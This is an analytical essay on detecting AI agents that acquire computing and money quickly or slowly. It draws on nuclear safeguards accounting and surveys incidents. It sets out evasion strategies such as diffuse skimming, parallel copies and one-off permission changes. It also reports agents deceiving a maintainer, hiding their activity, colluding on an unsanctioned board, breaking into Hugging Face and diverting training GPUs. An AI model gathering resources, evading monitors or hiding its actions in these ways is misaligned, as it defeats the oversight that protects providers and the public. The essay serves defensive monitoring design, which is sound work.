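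The argument also depends on keeping sessions separate. If the effects of bad actions carry over, the system reaches 100 bad actions after ten sessions without exceeding its usual error rate. For an agent that gathers resources, effects nearly always carry over, because money and copied files remain after a session ends.

### Four properties behind the two labels

The terms "concentrated" and "diffuse" each combine four properties: how many actions a failure involves, how much evidence each one provides, how long they take, and whether anyone can undo them. A bank robbery is concentrated in all four, while a clerk who pockets small change for a decade is diffuse in nearly all of them. AI agents can more freely combine concentrated properties with diffuse ones.

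Z measures the number of actions, but that number depends on what counts as one action. A monthly standing order is one action to the person who set it up and twelve transactions a year to the bank. This ambiguity matters for permissions, because an agent may change a permission once and then use it thousands of times.

A diffuse failure can leave as much evidence as a concentrated one, but the evidence is harder to collect. Suppose a misaligned agent is 1,000 times as likely as an honest customer to take a certain action. If one customer in 10,000 is such an agent, seeing a customer take that action raises the chance that the customer is one to about 9%, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to prove guilt. A thousand actions that an agent is only 0.7% more likely to take than an honest customer add up to about the same evidence, provided that they are independent and somebody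 combines them.

Combining evidence from separate records doesn't help if the individual actions provide none. Buhl and colleagues warn of errors that are "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful", which their checks on single claims might miss. In a company, giving an employee the right to enter invoices is routine, as is giving an employee the right to approve them, but giving one employee both rights is a well-known fraud risk. An auditor has to look at the two rights together, because neither decision is suspicious on its own.

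The same action can also become weaker evidence of scheming over time. Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment argues that a model attempting serious harm would probably give itself away at least once. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this, partly because the dangerous kind of misalignment might look much like the kinds that developers already detect and tolerate. If a scheming model takes unauthorised computing power in 10% of its tasks and other models do so in 0.01%, one incident is strong evidence of scheming, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If other models do so in 5% of tasks, the ratio falls to 2, and the developer learns almost nothing about why the model did it. Developers who tolerate careless rule-breaking therefore make deliberate rule-breaking harder to recognise, even when the agent doesn't try to hide it.

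Whether an agent is fast or slow depends on how quickly the defender responds. A month-long theft is slow if the company checks its accounts daily, but fast if it checks them once a year. In the low-stakes formula, k accounts for this response time. Defenders can therefore make an agent slower in this sense by reacting sooner, even if the agent doesn't change its behaviour.

The formula accounts for reversibility through U, which assumes good behaviour after the decision in question. A mistake that good behaviour can repair therefore counts as doing little harm, however alarming it looks. Deleting a file does almost no harm if there is a backup, while publishing a model's weights does a great deal because nobody can recall them. But correcting the model doesn't by itself repair what it did. If an agent opened an outside account before it was retrained, the account stays open until somebody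 finds and closes it.

### Four cases

The table uses the company from the earlier examples, where honest use of an account varies by σ = 100 GPU-hours a day. "Deviation" means how many standard deviations one action moves a single day's record above the baseline.

| Case | Actions | Deviation per action | Time | Total taken | What defenders can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open theft of 3,650 GPU-hours | 1 | 36.5 | 1 day | 3,650 | Little, once the computing is done |
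| Diversion of 10 GPU-hours a day | 365 | 0.1 | 1 year | 3,650 | Whatever the agent has yet to take |
| 10,000 copies taking 10 GPU-hours each | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 day | 100,000 | Little, once the computing is done |
| One permission change giving access to 10 GPU-hours a day | 1 | None in the usage record that day | 1 year | 3,650 | Whatever the agent has yet to take |

The open theft is fast and concentrated. Nobody could mistake a deviation of 36.5 standard deviations for a busy day, so stopping the theft depends only on whether someone reacts before the agent has finished.

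The daily diversion is slow and diffuse, and adds up to 1.9 standard deviations over the year. A provider that tests the annual total and accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest customer would catch it about 60% of the time. These two cases fit the argument for a forced choice, since the agent takes the same amount in both and gives up speed to become less visible.

The 10,000 copies are fast and diffuse. Each copy does what the patient agent does on one day of its year, so each record is just as unremarkable, but together the copies take 27 times as much in one day as the patient agent takes in the whole year. If the provider adds the right 10,000 accounts together, and their honest use varies independently, the total stands out by 10 standard deviations. With the slight correlation between customers considered earlier, it stands out by only about one. The agent gives up no speed and little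 stealth. Copies acting in parallel, a problem discussed earlier, therefore also show that diffuse harm can be fast.

A task that needs hundreds of agents doesn't have to take months. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July 2026, and that 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack was not a fully diffuse failure, because breaking into another company's systems is strong evidence of wrongdoing.

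The permission change is slow and concentrated, at least by number of actions. Its usage record looks the same as the daily diversion's, with 10 extra GPU-hours a day reaching 1.9 standard deviations after a year. The two differ in the permissions record, where one entry accounts for all the extra usage. That entry is damning at a company where agents never have a reason to change their own access, but it may look routine where they do so every day as part of their work. In that second case, the failure involves few actions, like a concentrated one, but leaves weak evidence, like a diffuse one.

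Anthropic's February 2026 list of possible routes to catastrophe also includes both concentrated and diffuse failures. It distinguishes diffuse sandbagging on safety research, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, from targeted sabotage of the same research. It also includes a persistent rogue deployment inside a company. Neither label fully describes this route, because the deployment might begin with a handful of actions but must then go unnoticed for a long time.

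The permission change also makes it much less dangerous for an agent to take resources slowly, because it has to expose itself only once. In the earlier two-year plan, a 3% risk of discovery each month left the agent a 48% chance of success. If the agent instead runs a 10% risk when it changes the permission and a 0.5% risk in each month that follows, its chance of lasting two years rises to 80%.

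But this also gives the defender a good place to look. If closer review raises the chance of catching the change itself from 10% to 50%, the agent's overall chance of success falls from 80% to 44%. Doubling the monthly risk to 1% would lower it only to 71%.

### Grave actions that leave time to respond

A commenter on Redwood Research's essay objected that a concentrated failure, in which one action is enough for disaster, often doesn't have to be stopped immediately. For example, an AI system might produce a batch of training data that would make the next generation of models misaligned. That could be catastrophic, but the developer has until the training run to find the data. Another of the commenter's examples is code that is catastrophically insecure but rarely runs.

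The objection is correct, and it distinguishes how long the agent takes to act from how long the harm then takes to become irreversible. The permission change takes seconds, but most of its harm comes months later, and the company can prevent the rest whenever it finds the entry. With the 10,000 copies, each action is trivial, but by the time the daily totals arrive, it may be too late to prevent any of the harm.

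The commenter's two examples are not equally reassuring, though. A developer usually knows when the next training run begins and can set a deadline for checking the data, but there may be nobody who knows when the insecure code will next run. It could be in a year or tomorrow morning, so the defender has plenty of time on average but can't count on having any. An agent's access to a dormant account is more like the code, since the agent decides when to use it.

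Extra time also doesn't help if nobody uses it. Anthropic had about seven months to find the January break-in described earlier, but didn't search for such cases until July.

### What friction changes

Two of the mixed cases show that a failure can be slow without being diffuse, and vice versa. The permission change is slow but doesn't need many actions, and the 10,000 copies aren't slow even though they need many. So friction doesn't reliably sort behaviour into two kinds, because different kinds of friction change different properties among the four.

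A cap makes taking more diffuse by raising the number of actions, but it slows the taking only if the agent is short of accounts. The capped agent in the earlier example could use one account for 100 days or 100 accounts for one day, and the cap alone doesn't favour either.

A delay mainly affects reversibility. A bank that holds transfers for two days can cancel payments it could not otherwise recover, no matter how many the agent sends at once. Identity checks and records affect evidence, because they let an investigator connect actions that mean little separately. A flat price affects none of the four.

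These measures do little about the permission change if they apply only to purchases from outside suppliers. Ten extra GPU-hours a day would also fit under any practical cap. For the argument to cover this case, the company has to treat a change in an agent's access as an acquisition in itself, with its own limits and records.

Even if friction makes an agent slow and diffuse, a problem that Christiano raised in 2021 remains. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Every decision there might be low-stakes, but AI systems could still do enormous damage if humans couldn't understand the pieces.

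Suppose friction makes each decision a tenth as harmful, and the system responds by making ten times as many decisions over ten times as long. Under the two-part formula, the limit on losses from errors that retraining corrects falls to about a third of what it was, but the limit on losses from errors that the signal misses stays the same, because the extra decisions cancel out the smaller harm from each.

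## The monitoring that fast and slow acquisition each require

Premise 5 is that defenders can monitor for fast and slow resource acquisition at the same time. They can, but the two kinds of monitoring need different records, staff and powers, and defenders can handle only a limited number of false alarms from the two combined.

| | Fast taking | Slow taking |
|---|---|---|
| What to watch | Sudden spending, bursts of new accounts, large outgoing transfers | Differences between what a provider supplied and what customers can account for |
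| Over what period | Minutes to days | Months to years |
| Who watches | The provider or bank, with automatic controls and staff on call | Auditors who don't depend on the agent's own records, ideally with data from several providers |
| Time to respond | Minutes for model weights, hours or days for payments and computing | Usually weeks |
| Costlier error | Missing a real theft, if stopping an honest customer is brief and reversible | Accusing an honest customer, since the records remain and a later check can catch what this one missed |

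A live alarm has to come with the power to stop the activity that triggers it. Without a cap on outgoing data, an agent can copy out a model's weights in minutes. If the alarm emails an engineer, who then has to find a manager, the weights will be gone before anyone decides what to do.

Slow acquisition leaves monitors more time, but the evidence builds up gradually, so they have to keep it. *Nuclear Reactor Safeguarding with Neutrino Detection for MOX Loading Verification* (2023) illustrates how much the length of a record matters. The study simulated a neutrino detector that checks whether a reactor holds the fuel it should. With 45 days of data, more than half of the core could be missing without the test revealing it. With 540 days, the average time between refuellings, the test could detect a 7% difference. These figures assume no background noise, so a real detector would do worse.

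Random audits are the other tool for detecting slow acquisition. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), nuclear inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers to find large thefts from a few. To find small thefts from many containers, they take more sensitive measurements of a random sample. Random sampling works best when the thefts are spread widely. If an agent skims from 1,000 of a provider's 100,000 accounts, an auditor who picks 230 at random has a 90% chance of including at least one that was skimmed. If the agent uses a single account, the auditor would have to check 90,000 for the same chance of finding it.

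An auditor who examines the account also has to recognise the theft. A loss of 10 GPU-hours a day doesn't stand out in a usage log that varies by 100 GPU-hours from day to day, so the auditor has to ask the customer which jobs it ordered and compare the answer with what the provider supplied. The permission change in the earlier table of four cases needs both kinds of monitoring, because the change takes seconds but the theft it allows lasts a year.

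### How inspectors account for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem since the 1960s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) distinguishes abrupt from protracted diversion. In abrupt diversion, a country removes a significant quantity in a single action. In protracted diversion, it removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over one material balance period, the time between two full stocktakings.

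A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. The IAEA estimates conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb if everything else were ready. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect an abrupt diversion, and allows more time in countries where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

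| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium oxide and similar compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The inspection goal for each plant has two components, timeliness and quantity. To meet the timeliness component, inspectors must check often enough to conclude that nobody has abruptly diverted a significant quantity during the year. To meet the quantity component, they must be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over the whole balance period, whether at once or gradually. The agency treats these as separate tasks, and a plant can meet one component and fail the other.

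The main tool for the quantity component is a figure called material unaccounted for:

(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, its books show 120 kg. If staff find only 117 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. This gap should be zero in a store of sealed fuel rods, because staff can count the rods, but it is rarely zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has an error. Inspectors then have to judge whether the gap is larger than the errors can explain.

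### Why large plants miss the goal

The hardest case is a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. The IAEA's standard figure for measurement error at such a plant is 1% of the plutonium in the balance. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) revisits Marvin Miller's 1990 calculation for the plant at Rokkasho in Japan, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. A significant quantity is about 0.1% of the plutonium that passes through the plant annually, a tenth of the measurement error.

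Miller assumed one stocktaking a year, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detection. A loss has to be 3.29 times the standard deviation of the measurement to be detected that reliably. That came to 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, which implies a standard deviation of about 75 kg and an alarm threshold of about 123 kg. Stealing 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

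Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, reaches a similar conclusion. Plants typically report gaps of about 0.5 to 1% of the material they process, from which Cochran infers that a country with a large plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection.

The 1% figure dates from the 1970s and was still in the IAEA's 2022 glossary. It describes what a plant should achieve in normal operation, so the best plants may do better. In 2005, Lyman regarded the safeguards at Rokkasho as the state of the art but found no report claiming that they could meet the IAEA's goals.

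Actual plants have had gaps much larger than 8 kg. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the gap had reached about 69 kg. The operator's instruments could measure the powder in place only to within about 15%, so even if all 69 kg was there, inspectors couldn't rule out that somebody had taken 8 kg. They wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes that held the equipment. The operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public, and then spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the boxes. In November 1996, it announced that the gap was below 10 kg.

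A reprocessing plant at Tokai had a cumulative plutonium shortfall of 206 kg, nearly 3% of all the plutonium it was thought to have processed since 1977. Japan later attributed 147 kg of this to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

At the Thorp plant in Britain, a pipe leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed, and the spilled liquid contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The leak was an accident, but it tested the plant's accounting much as a slow theft would have. The plant's accountants found the first sign of the leak, before any safety instrument did, and confirming it took another month. Reconciliation therefore detected the loss, but far too slowly to meet a one-month detection goal. In 2001, the operator had called its "near real time" accounting fully operational. After the leak,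 the operator said the accounts were meant to give overall balances, not to track material as it moved.

### Dividing the accounting period

An obvious remedy is to take stock more often. Miller found that weekly stocktakings would let a large plant detect an abrupt loss of 8 kg. But a full stocktaking takes about a week, so to do one weekly, a plant has to estimate the contents of its pipes and tanks while running. Statisticians then asked whether more frequent balances would also help against protracted diversion.

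In 1981, Avenhaus and Jaech proved that they may not. Suppose a thief wants to take a total of M over n periods and can divide it among them in any way. The inspector may use any test that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at a fixed level, and the thief chooses the pattern that is hardest to detect. The inspector's best guarantee comes from testing only the overall balance and ignoring every stocktaking in between. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence of Balance Periods*, give the guaranteed chance of detection as

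Φ(M/σ − z)

where σ is the standard deviation of the overall balance, z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x.

Each intermediate stock is the closing stock of one period and the opening stock of the next, so it cancels out when the inspector adds the balances together, along with any error in measuring it. If the inspector tests the periods separately, those errors affect the results. The inspector must also spread the permitted false alarms over many tests, and so set a higher threshold for each.

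Avenhaus and colleagues work through a case with two periods, a total loss of about 20 kg and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

| How the thief takes 20 kg | One test of the overall balance | A test after each period |
|---|---|---|
| Half in each period | 95% | 88% |
| All in the second period | 95% | 99.9% |

The overall test gives the same result for both patterns because it depends only on the total. Separate tests are better at detecting the sudden theft and worse at detecting the gradual one. They can also raise an alarm after the first period, which the overall test cannot do.

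The effect is much stronger with more periods. Avenhaus and colleagues then modelled a reprocessing plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes a year over 60 periods of five working days. They compared tests that add up the raw balances with tests that first subtract the value predicted from earlier balances, so that sudden changes stand out. Both groups included versions of CUSUM.

| Loss of plutonium | Tests that add up raw balances | Tests for sudden changes |
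|---|---|---|
| 50 kg in two bursts of six periods each | Under 10% | 98–99.9% |
| 500 kg spread evenly over all 60 periods | 90–94% | 22–50% |
| 50 kg spread evenly over all 60 periods | About 9% | About 5% |

When the first burst began in the 20th period, the tests for sudden changes raised the alarm in the 22nd to 24th on average. But when a loss of 50 kg, more than six significant quantities, was spread evenly over time, they detected it no more often than they raised false alarms. The tests have trouble distinguishing a theft that starts on the first day from an instrument that always reads slightly wrong. In one simulation, the loss ran from the first period to the 40th, and the tests mostly detected it only after it had stopped.

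Better measurement would help more than a better test. In this model, the standard deviation is 4 kg for one period and 154 kg for all 60, because a scale that reads slightly high does so every day, so its errors add up. If the operator recalibrated the instruments after every period, and lasting errors in measuring the stock were negligible, the 60-period figure would fall to about 21 kg. The smallest loss that the overall test catches 95% of the time would then drop from about 508 kg to 68 kg. Cloud providers have the same reason to check their meters against an independent standard.

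The theorem also applies to the earlier cloud provider example, where honest use of an account varies by 100 GPU-hours a day. Each row below allows a 5% chance of at least one false alarm over the year.

| Tests in a year | 10 GPU-hours a day, all year | 3,650 GPU-hours in one day |
|---|---|---|
| One, on the annual total | 60% | 60%, up to a year later |
| 12, on monthly totals | 20% | Nearly 100%, within a month |
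| 365, on daily totals | 7% | Nearly 100%, the same day |

A provider that replaces its annual audit with daily alarms therefore almost stops catching slow theft, because the daily tests use up its whole allowance of false alarms. Collecting data daily does no harm in itself. Splitting the allowance seems worthwhile. With 2.5% for the daily tests and 2.5% for the annual total, the provider still almost certainly catches a sudden theft and has about a 50% chance of catching a slow one.

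Avenhaus and colleagues make the same recommendation for plutonium. No single test is best against every pattern of loss, but a pair of tests, one for steady losses and one for sudden ones, covers most patterns. They advise against running every available test at once because the false alarms would become unmanageable. *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* (Avenhaus, 1982) justifies using a pair on the grounds that an inspector never knows in advance which strategy a thief will choose. A provider facing an AI agent doesn't know either, so it still needs to watch for fast taking even if friction pushes some agents towards taking resources slowly.

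### A thousand honest accounts for each bad one

False alarms are a bigger problem for a cloud provider than for the IAEA because a provider has so many customers. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a misaligned agent, and a test catches 99% of bad accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 accounts, the test will almost certainly flag the bad one, along with about 1,000 honest ones, so a flagged account has about a 0.1% chance of being bad. At half an hour each, investigating the flagged accounts takes about 500 hours, or three months of one person's work, and running the test daily produces a new list each day.

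Making the test more sensitive would hardly help, because even a test that caught every bad account would still flag 1,000 honest ones. To flag only one honest account for each bad one, the provider would have to cut the share of honest accounts it flags from 1% to 0.001%.

A second test on the flagged accounts is more practical. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 10 honest accounts remain flagged, and the chance that a flagged account is bad rises to 9%. A third such test raises it to 91%. But real tests tend to wrongly flag the same accounts. An honest start-up that suddenly grows may set off one alarm for its usage, another for its new payment card and a third for hiring contractors abroad.

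The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds, so the same alarm can justify pausing accounts but not closing them. Suppose pausing an honest customer's jobs for an hour costs $50. Pausing all 1,000 flagged accounts then costs $50,000, which is worthwhile if it stops a theft that would have done more damage. Closing an honest account might cost $5,000 in lost business and complaints, or $5 million for the whole list.

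The speed of the theft therefore determines whether a missed theft or a false alarm does more harm. During a fast theft, the provider has no time for more tests, so it has to act on weak evidence and should choose an action it can easily undo. During a slow theft, it has time to run more tests before it disrupts any customer, and has little excuse for closing an honest account because of one flag.

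Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should accept a false-alarm rate higher than the usual 5% a year, just as travellers accepted stricter airport security after the September 2001 attacks. That is reasonable when inspectors watch a few dozen plants. But while 20 plants produce one false alarm a year at the 5% rate, 100,000 cloud accounts produce 5,000.

### The response behind an alarm

An alarm's value depends on the response that follows it. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 GPU-hours every hour, the alarm goes off after 10 minutes, and nobody with the authority to stop the agent is available for another 12 hours. The agent takes about 12,200 GPU-hours, nearly 99% of them after the alarm. Halving the detection time would save about 80 GPU-hours, while halving the response time would save 6,000.

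The IAEA has a rudimentary procedure for handling discrepancies, such as a mismatch between a plant's records and its stock. Inspectors record the discrepancy and, if it involves a significant quantity or more, classify it as a possible anomaly. The plant then does not fully meet its inspection goal unless the anomaly is resolved in good time. Avenhaus noted in 1982 that an alarm has to lead to a "second action level", at which inspectors find out whether it was justified, but that there were no precise procedures for doing this. He added that such procedures could change how both sides behave before the alarm.

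In practice, the second level has been the weak part. Lyman attributes disputes that lasted for years, including the one at Tokai, to the IAEA's reluctance to treat an unresolved gap as a violation. Cochran argues that the one-month goal for detecting missing plutonium may be too slow, because a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Even an alarm within days would leave too little time for the agency's staff to report to its board, the board to report to the UN Security Council, and diplomatic pressure to have any effect.

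AI developers and governments have less in place than the IAEA. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. It reports that no clear thresholds exist for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and that companies' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation. It recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory.

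Rehearsing the response matters most when an AI acquires resources quickly. A provider could authorise its systems to take small, reversible steps automatically, such as holding a transfer or freezing new purchases, and have a named person on call for larger ones, such as disconnecting a data centre. The provider needs to set these limits before an alarm, since nobody will negotiate them well during an emergency.

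Slow acquisition calls for a more patient response. If an auditor finds one account that an agent has used for a year, closing it immediately saves perhaps 10 GPU-hours a day and warns the agent. It may be better to preserve the logs and look for linked accounts in the pooled records first. But an agent that suspects it has been discovered has a reason to start taking resources quickly, as an agent facing replacement does. Investigators should therefore tighten the live limits on everything the agent might reach before they do anything it could notice.

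Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. This is the main argument against relying on periodic audits alone. An annual audit might detect slow acquisition, but only after the agent has copies of itself on servers that the auditor cannot shut down.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A GPU-hour leaves no material to weigh after an agent has used it, so an auditor can only compare one record with another. At Tokai, by contrast, the operator could open the boxes and recover the plutonium years after it went missing.

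That comparison can be very precise, because computers can count chip-hours almost exactly, whereas a reprocessing plant's measurements have a 1% error. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours to account for each day. If customers' jobs used 200,000, maintenance used 500 and the chips stood idle for 39,000, then 500 chip-hours are unaccounted for. But the comparison reveals only work that isn't attributed to anyone. If an agent pads a job that its company has authorised, or rents chips under a false name, every hour is accounted for and the gap is zero. The auditor then needs to know what the work was for, which meters don't record.

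Monitoring also requires records that the agent has not falsified. The tests that Avenhaus and colleagues compared assume that the plant operator's data are genuine, and inspectors have to verify this separately. An agent that runs a data centre's scheduling software could list its own jobs as idle time. A power meter outside the agent's control would help detect this, because busy chips draw much more electricity than idle ones.

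Countries under a comprehensive safeguards agreement must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA, which can compare one plant's shipments with another's receipts. No body has similar powers over computing, and each cloud provider or bank sees only its own customers. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources, but this would be much weaker than having inspectors with a right of entry.

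There is no agreed significant quantity for an AI agent either. One candidate is the computing needed to run a copy of a large model for a month, which is about 47,000 GPU-hours on 64 chips. An agent that takes 10 GPU-hours a day from each account would need almost 13 years to collect that much from one account, but 47 days from 100. The provider would therefore have to apply a quantity goal for computing to linked accounts together and reconcile them at least monthly.

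Even a perfect inventory would not reveal that an agent had stolen a copy of a model's weights, because copying a file, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves the original in place. Logs of outgoing traffic might later show that the copy had left, but only a live control on that traffic could have stopped it.

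## What AI agents have done so far

AI agents have got past several kinds of friction, both in tests and on the open internet. There is no well-documented case of an agent deliberately taking resources slowly to avoid notice. This is only limited evidence that none has done so, because nobody would know about an agent that did it well.

### Tests of getting money, computing power and accounts

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released *RepliBench*, which tests whether an AI agent could copy itself across the internet and keep running without human help. The institute worked backwards from that outcome to four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping the machines while avoiding human control. It divided these into 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in total. For safety, the agents worked in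 sealed environments and mostly dealt with simulated payment firms and cloud providers.

The tasks on resources included opening an account with Amazon's cloud service, with simulated email and text message checks, persuading simulated people to hand over money, and passing an identity check with a photo of a fake identity document and a matching selfie. Models were good at navigating providers' websites, renting machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency, and they had some success at persuasion. They failed the identity check completely, and some of their fake documents were little more than simple drawings. AISI concluded that models would struggle to use the ordinary financial system without human help.

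Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested for the accompanying paper, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. A task counts as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has a 52% chance of passing such a task, so the scores are a poor guide to how an agent would do on its first try. First tries matter when the target can learn from failed ones. A bank that has seen nine clumsy forgeries from one applicant will probably refuse the tenth, though an agent that sends one forgery to each of ten banks may go unnoticed unless the banks compare records.

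These results are now out of date. AISI expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because image generators had got better since it ran the tests. The scores may also have understated what the models could do, since some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to finish. But an agent that passed every task separately might still fail to combine them against real defences.

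AISI's tests in 2026 are more worrying. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes how the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol access to the real internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. Without being asked to, it invented several people and successfully used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. These identities had to convince a maintainer and not a bank, so the case doesn't show that newer models can pass document checks.

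When someone pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. This is the clearest published example of an agent hiding its actions from people. But it started hiding them only after it had attracted attention, and nothing in Transformer's account suggests that it had slowed down beforehand to avoid attention.

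### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the study of rogue deployments mentioned earlier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and explained how they used and monitored the models. METR divided the evidence into means (what harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards).

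It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This is close to the argument for a forced choice, with size in place of speed, because an agent could perhaps keep a small operation hidden but would lose a large one.

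METR also found that agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent than at engineering. Acquiring resources slowly depends on those weaker skills, so an agent that can do weeks of programming but can't tell what a monitor will notice may give itself away even if it has good reason to be patient.

The cheating on hard tasks mentioned earlier was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the risk report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to cover their tracks. But METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario. So far, agents have evidently hidden things mostly to get a task done.

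A METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitors by working inside the company for three weeks and posing as a misaligned model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR found that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so they would find it very hard to evade the monitors as the researcher did. Acting slowly doesn't help an agent if a monitor has already read its plan. However, this monitoring works only where the developer runs the model, so it would not cover a copy running on rented servers.

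METR acknowledges that each company could withdraw from the exercise without public notice until it had approved the release of its information. Companies could also remove details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

The findings cover only 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 but had apparently not published a second report by early December. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks on METR's behalf, but it was based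 only on Anthropic's document.

### ROME and the diverted training hardware

The known case that looks most like gathering resources involves ROME, an experimental coding agent from researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba. During training runs in late 2025, ROME diverted GPUs to mining cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside server. Particle News reports that it did both without being prompted to. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*, the researchers found out because a firewall flagged policy violations, unusual traffic and patterns typical of mining.

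The researchers first suspected an ordinary security failure, such as loose network settings or an outside break-in, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. The violations then recurred in several training runs without a clear pattern, and the researchers traced them to the agent.

People disagree about what this shows. Commentators cited in another MEXC article see it as instrumental convergence. According to that article, ROME ran at around 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Tom's Hardware instead attributes the mining to reinforcement learning, which encouraged the agent to explore different sequences of actions. If so, ROME may have started mining by chance rather than to gain resources for another goal.

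The published account of ROME's mining shows that training can produce an agent that diverts hardware to a profitable use, but it is weak evidence that the agent had a plan. An agent that wanted computing power for itself would have little reason to use that power for mining unless it planned to use the money later. A record of ROME spending the money, or reasoning about what the money was for, would be stronger evidence for instrumental convergence. The account is based on firewall alerts and model logs, and it gives limited technical detail.

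Mining traffic is recognisable whether it comes from one GPU or a thousand, so ROME could not have avoided detection by this firewall just by mining more slowly. If it had instead used the spare GPUs to run extra copies of itself inside the same cluster, it might have produced no suspicious traffic.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face and Anthropic's four disclosed incidents, agents were mainly trying to complete cybersecurity tests, not to gather resources. Many of the usual safeguards were switched off so that the developers could measure what the models could do. But the agents took passwords, accounts and access to machines along the way, so the incidents still provide evidence about friction.

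*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had meant many of these agents to work alone and without internet access, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one foothold to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours.

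How long OpenAI took to notice depends on what counts as noticing. OpenAI gives these dates:

- **12 May:** An agent leaves the first message for other agents.
- **Late May:** An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and also sees forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the test and the message board, but the on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test.
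- **4 July:** The agents' heavy traffic crashes the internal service that hosts the board. OpenAI takes the service offline the next day and revokes the agents' credentials.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, the agents have a new message board.
- **11–13 July:** The agents break into Hugging Face.
- **19 July:** Another alert leads to the investigation that uncovers the whole affair.

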